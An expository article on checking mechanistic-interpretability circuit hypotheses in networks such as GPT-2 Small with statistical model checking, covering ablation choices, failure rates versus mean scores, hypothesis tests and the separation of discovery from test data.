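# Validating Circuit Hypotheses with Statistical Model Checking

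## Circuit hypotheses, proof and sampling: the background

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers try to break a network into parts that a person can understand. They often arrive at a circuit hypothesis, which is the claim that a specific set of the network's components, connected in a specific way, accounts for one behaviour. To test this claim, they usually run the network on a few thousand examples, alter its internal values, and report an average.

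Statistical model checking comes from formal methods, a different field in which computer scientists use mathematics to establish that hardware and software meet their specifications. Statistical model checking also involves running a system many times, but it ends in a decision with a stated chance of error. Circuit researchers have already borrowed some of its statistics, but not yet the whole procedure.

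### The indirect-object circuit

A much-studied circuit is in GPT-2 Small, a language network with about 124 million parameters. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the network continues with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of the network that produce this answer. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored each sentence by its logit difference, the network's raw output score (logit) for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

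*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses a different count and puts the same network's accuracy on the same task at 79.7%. The two figures need not conflict, because "Mary" can be more probable than "John" and still less probable than some third word. In Wang and colleagues' data, the right name had an average probability of only 49%. The choice of templates could also play a part. Either way, a test needs a more precise claim than "the network can do this task".

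The hypothesis concerns attention heads, the components that carry information from one word's position to another's. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and Wang and colleagues assigned 26 of those 144 heads to seven groups. Three groups do the main work:

1. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) pass this signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the next group's attention away from "John".
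3. Name Mover Heads copy the name that remains, "Mary", to the output.

Two of the other groups, Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads, detect the repetition by a second route. Negative Name Mover Heads make the correct answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues could only guess why. The researchers found the last group, the Backup Name Mover Heads, by accident. When they disabled all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because heads that normally do something else began to copy the name. Disabling part of a network can therefore change how the rest works, which complicates every test of this kind.

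### A single test run

Researchers disable a component by ablating it, which means overwriting its output while the network runs. The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the usual level of the signal. Wang and colleagues instead used mean ablation, which replaces each output with its average over a set of reference sentences. Averaging removes whatever varies across those sentences and keeps whatever is constant. Their reference sentences kept the templates of the original sentences but used three unrelated names. In the originals, one name always occurs twice, so averaging over them would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, which the circuit is supposed to compute.

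Resample ablation replaces the component's value with its value from another input chosen at random. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that mean ablation inserts an average value, while resampling inserts many different values in turn and averages their effects.

Both are closely related to activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter runs the network on one prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs it on a second prompt, overwrites selected activations with the saved ones, and sees how the output changes. Copying from an intact prompt into a corrupted one shows which activations suffice to restore the behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction shows which are necessary for it. A finer version, path patching, alters only what one component passes to another, so it tests the connections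 as well as the components. To confirm a whole circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda advise corrupting everything outside it, with prompts that vary every quantity in the hypothesis, and checking that the behaviour survives.

One test run of the indirect-object circuit consists of drawing a sentence, running the intact network on it, and running the network on it again with every attention head outside the circuit overwritten. The two outputs are then compared and recorded as "agree" or "disagree" by a criterion chosen beforehand, for instance that both rank the same name higher. Wang and colleagues left the network's other parts, such as its MLP layers (the blocks between the attention layers), untouched, so their hypothesis covers attention heads only.

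However, they averaged the logit difference over all sentences instead of recording agreement on each one. The circuit averaged about 3.10, or 87% of the full network's 3.56. A circuit could average 3.10 by scoring 3.10 on every sentence, or by scoring about 3.2 on 98% of sentences and −2, a clear win for "John", on the other 2%. Comparing averages also lets sentences on which the circuit overshoots the network cancel those on which it falls short. The 87% was also measured in one particular set-up. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution among the choices that can decide the outcome of such an experiment, and notes that researchers often leave them implicit.

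### Model checking, exhaustive and statistical

Model checking is a method for checking whether a system satisfies a formal property in every possible run. An engineer describes the system, such as a communication protocol, as a finite set of states with transitions between them. The engineer writes the property in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "these two processes never enter the critical section together". A program then searches the states exhaustively. If the property fails, most such programs also produce a run in which it fails. In their 2007 Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis count this among the method's most valuable features.

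The obstacle is the number of states, which can grow exponentially with the size of the system. A system of n processes with m states each can have mⁿ joint states, and an n-bit counter has 2ⁿ. Specialists call this state explosion. Clever encodings have made it possible to check much larger systems of some kinds, but no encoding removes the problem in the worst case. Language networks are especially hard to check exhaustively because a vocabulary of ten thousand words allows 10⁶⁰ different strings of fifteen words.

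In *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (2002), Younes and Simmons proposed sampling instead of searching to test the claim that a property of a probabilistic system holds with probability at least θ. Their method simulates runs of the system, records 1 for each run in which the property holds and 0 for each run in which it does not, and accepts or rejects the claim based on the tally. Before the first run, the user sets two error probabilities: α, the largest acceptable chance of rejecting a true claim, and β, the largest acceptable chance of accepting a false one.

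No finite sample can reliably distinguish a probability of exactly θ from one just below it, so Younes and Simmons put an indifference region around θ, a narrow band in which they accept either verdict. With θ = 0.99 and a band of 0.005 on each side, the error limits apply only if the true probability is at least 0.995 or at most 0.985. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes the simplest procedure, which fixes a number of runs n and a cut-off c, and accepts the property if more than c runs satisfy it. Younes and Simmons preferred a sequential probability ratio test, which stops once there is enough evidence to decide.

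Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, estimate the probability to within a chosen accuracy and then compare the estimate with the threshold. They use one confidence parameter in place of two error rates. The number of runs depends on the accuracy and the confidence, not on the number of states, so the user knows it in advance.

They tried this on the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which neighbours at a round table must share forks without bringing the whole table to a halt. With 10 philosophers, the exact checker PRISM took 12 seconds and sampling took 125. With 25 philosophers, the system had about 10²⁴ states, and PRISM took 2,470 seconds while sampling took 531. PRISM ran out of memory at 30 philosophers, but sampling still worked at 100. Sampling's answers, however, are not certain. Legay (2011), in *Distributed Parametric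 and Statistical Model Checking*, calls the approach a trade-off between testing and formal verification, which seems right.

### Where the randomness comes from

Statistical model checking assumes a system that behaves randomly, but a neural network usually gives the same output every time for the same sentence and intervention. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, states that chance enters only when the tester draws the sentence and the intervention. Statistical model checking can still legitimately be used here. Agha and Palmskog (2018), in *A survey of statistical model checking*, list inputs that follow a probability distribution among the ordinary reasons why a system behaves stochastically.

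So the tester has to supply two rules. The input distribution D determines how to draw sentences, and the intervention distribution Π determines how to draw the internal changes. If the tester always inserts the same averages, Π has only one outcome. With resample ablation, Π also covers the draw of the other sentence. The failure rate is then

p = the probability that circuit and network disagree, for an input drawn from D and an intervention drawn from Π.

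Whether p is at most some small ε is the question Younes and Simmons asked, with agreement as the property and θ = 1 − ε.

The question has no answer without D and Π. Legay and Delahaye warn that statistical model checking does not work for systems with nondeterminism, meaning choices to which nobody has assigned probabilities. If a user tries it on such a system anyway, PRISM makes those choices uniformly at random and displays a warning, according to its manual page *Statistical Model Checking*. Picking "any sentence in which one person gives another something" is a choice of this sort, because the description doesn't assign probabilities to the sentences.

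The intervention rule can matter as much as the input rule. Asiaee compressed a small network that recognises handwritten digits, then swapped internal values between pairs of images in both the original and compressed networks and compared the networks' predictions. The same two networks agreed in an estimated 98.4% of trials when each value was swapped with probability 0.1, but in only 55.9% when the probability was 0.5.

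Younes (2004), in *"Black-Box" Probabilistic Verification*, considers systems for which the tester has only a fixed set of recorded runs. The tester can compute a p-value afterwards but cannot set limits on the error beforehand. Circuit testers who hold a network's weights are better placed than those who have only a published list of results, because they can generate new runs for as long as the computing budget lasts.

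Asiaee's work also comes closest to statistical model checking of the indirect-object circuit. It copies a circuit's heads from the intact sentence into a corrupted one and puts a confidence bound on the mean share of the logit difference that this restores. For a 13-head version of the circuit, 102 runs were enough to show a mean recovery of at least 0.90 at 95% confidence. This bounds an average, though, and p remains unmeasured. The average also distinguishes poorly between circuits, since three Name Mover Heads alone recovered an estimated 0.964, compared with 0.972 for all 13. Heimersheim and Nanda's account of patching suggests that this is because a head late in the network, copied from the intact run, has already received intact signals from everything before it. The bound is sound, but it is weak evidence about the other ten heads.

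### Three kinds of assurance

For one and the same circuit, a tester could offer an average score, a sampled guarantee or a worst-case guarantee.

| Assurance | What it claims | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | On the sentences tested, the circuit keeps 87% of the network's mean logit difference. | How often circuit and network disagree on a single sentence, and how far a fresh sample would move the figure. |
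| Sampled guarantee | Under D and Π, circuit and network disagree with probability at most ε, by a procedure that errs with probability at most δ. | Which cases make up the failures that ε allows, and what happens on inputs that D yields rarely or never. |
| Worst-case guarantee | No input in a stated set makes circuit and network disagree. | What happens on every input outside that set. |

Wang and colleagues measured the 87%. The other two rows show the form a stronger claim about their circuit would take. Researchers have begun to prove worst-case guarantees for circuits, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), but only for small networks or restricted input regions.

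Two of Wang and colleagues' experiments show how much a sampled guarantee can fail to cover. In the first, they added a sentence to the prompt, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The network then scored "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. These are the network's error rates, and the researchers left the circuit's behaviour on such prompts to later work. The original templates never produce prompts of this form, so if D consists of those templates, no number of draws from it will show whether the circuit and network still agree on them.

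The second experiment used interventions to test whether the circuit is complete. If it is, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full network should leave the two performing alike. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try, so Wang and colleagues drew ten at random and also removed whole groups of heads. The gaps in performance were small each time. They then ran a greedy search, adding one head at a time to the removed set to make the gap as large as possible, and found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

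Ten draws are very few. If a quarter of all subsets had large gaps, ten random draws would miss all of them about one time in eighteen. A proper sampled guarantee would use far more draws and could rule out the possibility that a quarter, or even a hundredth, of subsets have large gaps. If only one subset in a million has a large gap, a guarantee with ε = 0.01 and Π uniform over subsets would be correct, and every subset that the greedy search found would fall within the 1% that the guarantee allows to have large gaps.

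## Stating the hypothesis as a property that can be checked

No sample can settle whether "these 26 heads do the work". The phrase leaves open which sentences count, what happens to the rest of the network, and how closely the two outputs must match. A tester first has to replace it with a property that is definitely true or false. The general form is

P(circuit and network disagree) ≤ ε under D and Π.

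Stating the hypothesis as a checkable property requires choosing the input distribution, the intervention distribution, how to judge a single run, the threshold ε, and what result would refute it.

### The five choices for the indirect-object circuit

For D, a tester can reuse the 15 templates of Wang and colleagues, but still has to specify details such as how often the repeated name comes first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John ...") rather than second. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the circuit scores consistently higher when the repeated name comes first, so the mix of the two orders affects the result.

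Π has to specify where to intervene as well as what to insert. Wang and colleagues count a head as part of the circuit only at certain word positions, so the circuit contains 1.1% of all pairs of head and position. A strict test therefore also overwrites the 26 heads at positions where they aren't part of the circuit. For mean ablation, the number of reference sentences also matters. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template, and Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's score rises steadily as that number grows.

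With resample ablation, the tester has to decide how to pair the two sentences. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) drew the second sentence independently of the first, so the two could differ in place and object. The dataset they started from paired sentences that differed only in names, which is probably an easier test. Either rule is valid if the tester states it and draws a new pair for each run.

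The verdict could depend on which of the two names ranks higher, on the most likely next word, or on the whole list of probabilities. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso compared the whole lists using the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero if they are identical. Over a million pairs of sentences, the divergence between the indirect-object circuit and the network averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. It exceeded 7.99 in 5% of pairs and 9.25 in 1%, so p is about 5% with the first cut-off and about 1% with the second. A value of p means little unless its cut-off is also given. The worst pairs often involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suspect that parts of the network outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

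They also tested the greater-than circuit, which completes phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. In the ten pairs where the circuit and the network diverged most, both still had the same most likely next word, so a test that compared only that word would have counted all ten as agreements.

The network's error rate gives a natural scale for ε. GPT-2 Small ranks the wrong name higher in 0.7% of Wang and colleagues' sentences. The simple rule "answer with the name that occurs once" is always right, so it disagrees with the network on exactly those sentences. With ε = 0.01, the rule would pass without explaining any of the network's mistakes. If the hypothesis is supposed to cover the mistakes, ε must be well below 0.007, or D must contain only sentences that the network gets wrong.

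A single disagreement refutes the claim that the circuit and network always agree, but not the claim that p ≤ ε. To refute that claim, a tester needs enough disagreements to conclude, at the stated error rate, that p > ε. Failing to establish p ≤ ε doesn't necessarily refute it, since there may just have been too few runs.

In one complete version of the property, each trial draws a sentence from the 15 templates, with both name orders equally likely, and a second sentence from the same template with three unrelated names. The trial then overwrites every attention head, at every position outside the circuit, with its value from the second sentence. The property holds if the altered and intact networks rank the same name higher with probability at least 0.99. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso come close to checking this, since they draw both sentences at random and compare outputs run by run,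 but they report divergences rather than how often the two names change places.

### Failure rates and mean scores

Most published circuit scores are means and, like Wang and colleagues' 87%, do not determine p, the probability that a run fails. Let R be the share of the network's logit difference that the circuit recovers on one run, and count the run as a failure if R is below 0.5. If R is 0.96 on every sentence, the mean is 0.96 and p is 0, but if R is 1 on 96% of sentences and 0 on the other 4%, the mean is still 0.96 and p is 0.04.

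If R always lies between 0 and 1, a mean of 0.96 puts an upper bound on p. The average shortfall from 1 is 0.04, and each failure has a shortfall of more than 0.5, so p is below 0.04/0.5 = 0.08. But R can exceed 1, and then this bound no longer holds. For example, a circuit with R = 0 on half the sentences and R = 1.92 on the other half also averages 0.96, but it fails half the time.

Miller and colleagues found that R varies widely between sentences. For some sentences, the indirect-object circuit recovered tens of thousands of per cent of the logit difference, and the middle half of the R values spanned up to 50 percentage points. They concluded that the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual sentences.

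The order of averaging and dividing also matters. Wang and colleagues divided one mean by another, while Miller and colleagues computed a percentage for each sentence and averaged those, which gave a substantially higher result. Part of the reason must be sentences on which the network hardly prefers either name. If the network's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the percentage for that sentence is 10,000%. A failure rate counts each run as at most one failure, but it also counts a narrow miss the same as a gross one.

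### Null hypotheses about circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made an early attempt to state such properties formally. They tested six circuits. Two were in Tracr networks, which researchers compile from a program instead of training, so the true circuit is known. The others were the indirect-object circuit, the greater-than circuit, an induction circuit (which continues repeated text, for example completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley") and a docstring circuit (which predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation).

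A hypothesis test begins with a null hypothesis, which the tester gives up only if the data would be very unlikely under it. In their three "idealized" tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has an ideal property:

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the probability that the circuit outscores the network is within 0.1 of one half.
- **Independence:** once the tester has knocked out the circuit, the score of what remains is statistically independent of the full network's score.
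- **Minimality:** removing a given edge (a connection between two components) changes the circuit's score more than removing a useless edge does, in over 90% of comparisons. To get useless edges, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its new edges. A circuit fails if the null hypothesis falls for any edge tested, after a correction for the number of edges.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
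|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on how well either circuit matched the network.

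The passes are harder to interpret, because a circuit passes whenever the data are too weak to reject the null hypothesis. Suppose a circuit outscores the network on only 30% of inputs, outside the permitted band of 40% to 60%. With ten inputs, an equivalence test at the 5% level would still pass it about 85% of the time. Shi and colleagues used more data, but they acknowledge that they did not study this kind of error for the equivalence and independence tests. With a sampled guarantee, the null hypothesis is instead that p exceeds ε, so a circuit does not pass when the sample is too small to reject it.

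The equivalence test also doesn't measure how closely a circuit matches the model. A circuit that recovered exactly 87% of a positive logit difference on every sentence would fail because it would score below the model every time, while one that scored far too high on half the sentences and far too low on the rest would pass.

In Shi and colleagues' two "flexible" tests, a circuit passes only if the null hypothesis is rejected. For sufficiency, the null hypothesis is that there is at most a 0.9 probability that the circuit matches the network better than a random circuit does. For partial necessity, it is that there is at most a 0.9 probability that knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out a random one. They drew 100 random circuits for each test, so at the 5% level a circuit has to win at least 96 of the 100 comparisons.

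The published circuits did better on these tests. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits outperformed random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges, and the other two outperformed random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing equally large random sets from the rest of the network. When the random sets could come from anywhere in the network, this was no longer true of the docstring circuit.

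Oddly, for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, knocking out the whole network did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This happened when the inserted values came from a similar sentence with key words changed, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues concluded that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

Both flexible tests sample circuits at random, and they average the match with the network over inputs before making each comparison. A circuit can therefore win all 100 comparisons and still fail on a sizeable share of sentences.

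### Checking the steps as well as the output

Many hypotheses also specify what each part of the circuit computes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) derives the interventions from such a hypothesis. If a component is supposed to compute only whether the first number in the input exceeds 3, a tester may replace its value on (5, 6, 7) with its value on (8, 0, 4), and the behaviour should persist. The algorithm makes such swaps throughout the network at once, choosing at random among inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis. The hypothesis therefore determines Π.

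The result is again a mean, the share of performance that the network retains. For a small network that checks whether brackets balance, it was 84% to 88% under partial accounts and 72% under the most detailed one. For induction heads, it was 35% under a simple account and 86% under a much-amended one. Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and Redwood Research warns that it can fail to reject a false hypothesis. Few others adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, one of its creators, later suggested this was partly because it makes people's explanations look bad. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) still relied on mean ablation and left full causal scrubbing to future work.

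Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, turned the step-by-step comparison into failure rates. They treat an explanation as a program that a person can read, and divide the program and the network into matching steps. One function translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. Their four axioms each require an equality to hold with probability at least 1 − ε for an input drawn from D:

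1. **Prefix equivalence:** after the first i steps, the network's translated state equals the program's.
2. **Component equivalence:** the same holds for step i alone, if the program starts that step from the network's own translated state.
3. **Prefix replaceability:** if the program's first i steps replace the network's, the final output stays the same.
4. **Component replaceability:** if only step i is replaced, the final output stays the same.

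The first axiom is still needed alongside the second, because errors can accumulate across steps. If each of 20 steps may be wrong 5% of the time, the whole chain may be wrong up to 100% of the time.

To check an axiom, Palumbo and colleagues count violations on test inputs and report the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the violation rate. This is very nearly a sampled guarantee. The main difference is that they calculate ε from the test results, whereas in statistical model checking the tester fixes it beforehand.

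Their main case is a two-layer network for 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of two-part conditions such as "x₀ or not x₁". The network handles formulas with ten conditions and up to five variables, with 99.76% accuracy. According to their explanation, the first layer reads in the conditions. In the second, 34 neurons evaluate the formula under particular assignments, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of them is active. They described these neurons with decision trees and with simpler lists of the assignments that activate each neuron.

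| Step | ε for the internal state (axioms 1 and 2) | ε for the output (axioms 3 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the conditions | 0.0000374 | 0.0418 |
| Trying assignments, decision trees | 0.182 | 0.0128 |
| Trying assignments, simple lists | 0.309 | 0.0029 |

The simple lists reproduce the output more accurately than the decision trees but describe the neurons less accurately, so a tester who compared only outputs would choose the worse description of the neurons.

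The figures also depend heavily on what counts as equal. The 0.0000374 reflects no violations in 80,000 formulas, but only if "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" count as the same condition. If order matters, ε is 0.849. Ignoring order is reasonable here, since it makes no difference to the problem and little to the network's second layer. A similar choice is more worrying in Palumbo and colleagues' other case, a network that does modular addition. The second step matched perfectly when they treated two states as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream, but ε was 1 when they rounded the values to one decimal place instead. They admit that the more generous rule limits what the first two axioms can reveal about the network's internals.

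The low output figures for the 34 neurons also depended on using 2 as the replacement value for active neurons, well above the 0.5 at which a neuron counted as active. Without this boost, ε rose to 0.249 for the decision trees and 0.135 for the lists.

### The intervention is part of the claim

Miller and colleagues found the same sensitivity in ordinary circuit tests. They list six choices: how finely to divide the network, whether to overwrite components or the connections between them, what value to insert, at which word positions to insert it, whether to destroy a signal or restore it, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. No two of the seven published studies they compared had made the same six choices.

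They then varied some of these choices for the indirect-object circuit. Overwriting connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores than the original 87%. Scores were lower when they inserted values from single sentences instead of averages, and when they overwrote at every position. Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' stated hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

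One of the Tracr networks shows that these differences are not just noise. It computes the proportion of characters so far that are x's, and one of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with zero destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but replacing it with the value from another input leaves the information intact, so the connection can be left out. Miller and colleagues similarly say that, for GPT-2 Small, zero ablation suits a circuit meant to include the decision to output some name, while mean ablation suits one that only has to choose which name.

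Work from 2026 finds the same problem in newer networks. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the network's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values barely vary between questions. The network depends on these neurons being active, but Yavuz found no sign that they carry information about a particular capital, such as Paris. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), the accuracy of circuits selected with values from altered prompts fell to 0.00 under mean ablation in two networks but stayed at 0.92 in a third.

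*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only the connections the search had selected, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) combined the options for seven such choices on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, taking every option from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit. Mahale turned each circuit into a standard statement about where in the network the behaviour sits and how widely it is spread. Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Of the two most common statements, one placed the behaviour in the early layers and the other in the late layers. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. With size held fixed and left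 out of the statement, the figure drops to 27.1%, which is still a lot of disagreement about location. Agreeing on the ablation method alone would lower the 73.2% only to 70.1%, and agreeing on the metric alone would lower it to 59.4%. The verdict rule therefore needs to be stated as carefully as Π.

One precaution is to repeat the test under a second intervention. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, runs its main experiments with both zero and mean ablation. Bounding p separately for each intervention gives a stronger guarantee than combining them in a single Π. If Π picks one of four methods with equal probability and p is at most 0.01 overall, the circuit could still fail 4% of the time under one of them.

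### A precise test of the wrong property

Even if a tester makes all these choices well and shows that p is at most 0.001, the circuit may not be how the network produces the behaviour, because a quite different circuit might pass the same test.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed how common this can be in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR (true if exactly one of two inputs is true). They then enumerated its circuits and ran each one with everything else removed. Eighty-five circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and each could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 ways on average. All 85 have a failure rate of zero on the test data, so a larger sample of the same kind would not help to choose between them. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number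 of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations but did not remove the problem.

Méloux and colleagues discuss one reply, that uniqueness may not matter. Any of the 85 circuits is enough to predict what the network does under D and Π, but most of them must be wrong or at least incomplete as explanations of how the network does it. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit solves this, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to dismiss a different explanation.

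It's less clear how serious the problem is in language networks. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five networks with up to 1.4 billion parameters, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different but worked about equally well on each other's inputs, which suggests that they describe the same computation in different ways. Mahale's circuits, however, tended to be right on different sentences, with agreement barely above chance at every circuit size. The results may differ because Makou and colleagues kept one search method and varied the words, while Mahale varied the method. Yavuz used questions that take two steps to answer and looked at 28 cases in which altering 12 neurons changed the network's preferred answer. In 17 of them, altering either of two groups with no neurons in common was enough to change the answer.

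A low failure rate supports the claim that a circuit suffices under D and Π, but the claim that it is the mechanism needs more evidence. A useful check is to run the same test on a rival, such as the three Name Mover Heads that scored almost as well as Asiaee's 13-head circuit. Asiaee copied intact values into a corrupted run. If the tester instead corrupts everything outside the circuit under test, the three heads receive no signal about which name to avoid, so they should disagree with the network far more often than the full circuit does.

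## Separating the data that found the circuit from the data that tests it

The tests described so far take the circuit as given. In practice, it comes from a manual or automated search for the parts of the network that do best on some set of examples. Counting failures on those same examples will tend to underestimate the circuit's failure rate, because the search favoured circuits that happened to do well on them.

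### Why the discovery examples cannot test the circuit

Suppose a search compares 1,000 circuits on 100 sentences, and each circuit disagrees with the network on 5% of sentences drawn from D, independently of the other circuits. Each circuit has a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of agreeing with the network on all 100 sentences, so about six of the 1,000 will, and the search will return one of those. If the circuit had been chosen in advance, 100 runs without a disagreement would justify the claim, at 95% confidence, that its disagreement rate p is below 3%. The claim is false for the circuit the search returned, because its p is 5%. Under these assumptions, searching and testing on the same sentences leads to this false claim more than 99% of the time, although the stated confidence level allows an error rate of at most 5%.

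Real circuits share components and tend to fail on the same sentences, which makes the effect smaller, but there are also far more candidates. The graph of GPT-2 Small that Mahale searched has 32,491 edges, and any subset of them is a possible circuit.

A fresh sample solves the problem because the choice of circuit doesn't depend on it. Each new sentence from D makes the circuit fail with probability p, independently of the other sentences, however the tester found the circuit. In the example, the circuit would fail on about five of 100 new sentences, and its chance of passing on all 100 would again be 0.6%. A few new sentences may repeat discovery sentences, which is harmless if the tester drew them independently from D. Removing the repeats would change the distribution being sampled.

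The test sentences must not influence any choice that shapes the circuit, including its size. Makou and colleagues used ACDC, an automated method that removes a connection if doing so changes the network's output by less than a threshold. They split each set of 1,500 sequences into 1,050 for discovery, 225 for choosing the threshold and 225 for testing. If a circuit fails its test and the tester uses the failures to repair it, the repaired circuit needs a new test sample.

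Statisticians can also adjust a bound for the search instead of using new data, an approach called selective inference. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the field's modern tools. It requires a mathematical description of how the search chose the circuit, so using a fresh sample is usually simpler.

Fresh data cannot make up for a poor selection criterion, though. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) kept discovery prompts separate from evaluation prompts, but choosing circuits by faithfulness (how closely their outputs match the network's) sometimes favoured the circuit that performed the task worse on held-out prompts. In one group of pairs that faithfulness ranked the wrong way round under zero ablation, the chosen circuit scored an average of 11.75 percentage points lower than the other. A fresh test would still give an unbiased estimate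 of the chosen circuit's performance, even though a better circuit was available.

### Whether other data would have given another circuit

Even a test on fresh data evaluates only the circuit that the search returned, and a different set of discovery sentences might have led to a different circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how often this happens by rerunning edge attribution patching (EAP), a popular family of discovery methods, mostly in a version called EAP-IG.

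EAP uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if an edge carried its value from a corrupted sentence. It averages these estimates over the dataset and keeps the edges with the highest scores. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients at several points between the corrupted and the intact input. The researchers applied it to GPT-2 Small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and a version of Llama trained to follow instructions.

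The main experiment used 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset. A bootstrap resample has as many examples as the original dataset, but they are drawn with replacement, so some examples appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The study also generated new datasets, paraphrased the prompts, and varied the corruption and the method's settings.

They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in either. Two 20-edge circuits with 16 edges in common score 16/24, or 0.67. They also measured circuit error, the share of examples on which the circuit and the network give different outputs, which estimates p. Their formula computes this share on the same dataset that supplies the bootstrap examples, so the bootstrap errors may be somewhat too low.

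| Network and task | Overlap, bootstrap | Error, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 Small, subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

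Across all networks and tasks, overlap averaged 0.56 under the bootstrap, 0.79 with new datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. Méloux and colleagues infer, perhaps too optimistically, that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges. For Llama's indirect-object circuits, the error was 0.66 in one experiment and 0.15 in the other. Repeated sentences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the underlying datasets probably also differed in some other way.

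Some of the instability comes from the network. When the researchers computed the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 Small, it varied from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of about half its mean. EAP's estimates varied more, often with a standard deviation larger than their mean. The final selection then amplifies small differences, because a slight change in score can add or remove an edge near the cut-off.

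Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average overlap and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, justify their settings, and check how the circuit changes with the intervention. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable. Of the eight combinations of network and task in their bootstrap results, only GPT-2 Small on subject–verb agreement reaches 0.8, with a circuit of a single edge.

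*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits in vision networks became steadily more stable as the number of discovery examples grew. A better estimate of each edge's effect can also help. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) modified EAP-IG to give more weight to gradients from steps in which the edge's own value changes more. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, and the circuits from their method overlapped about as much as those from EAP-IG, or more.

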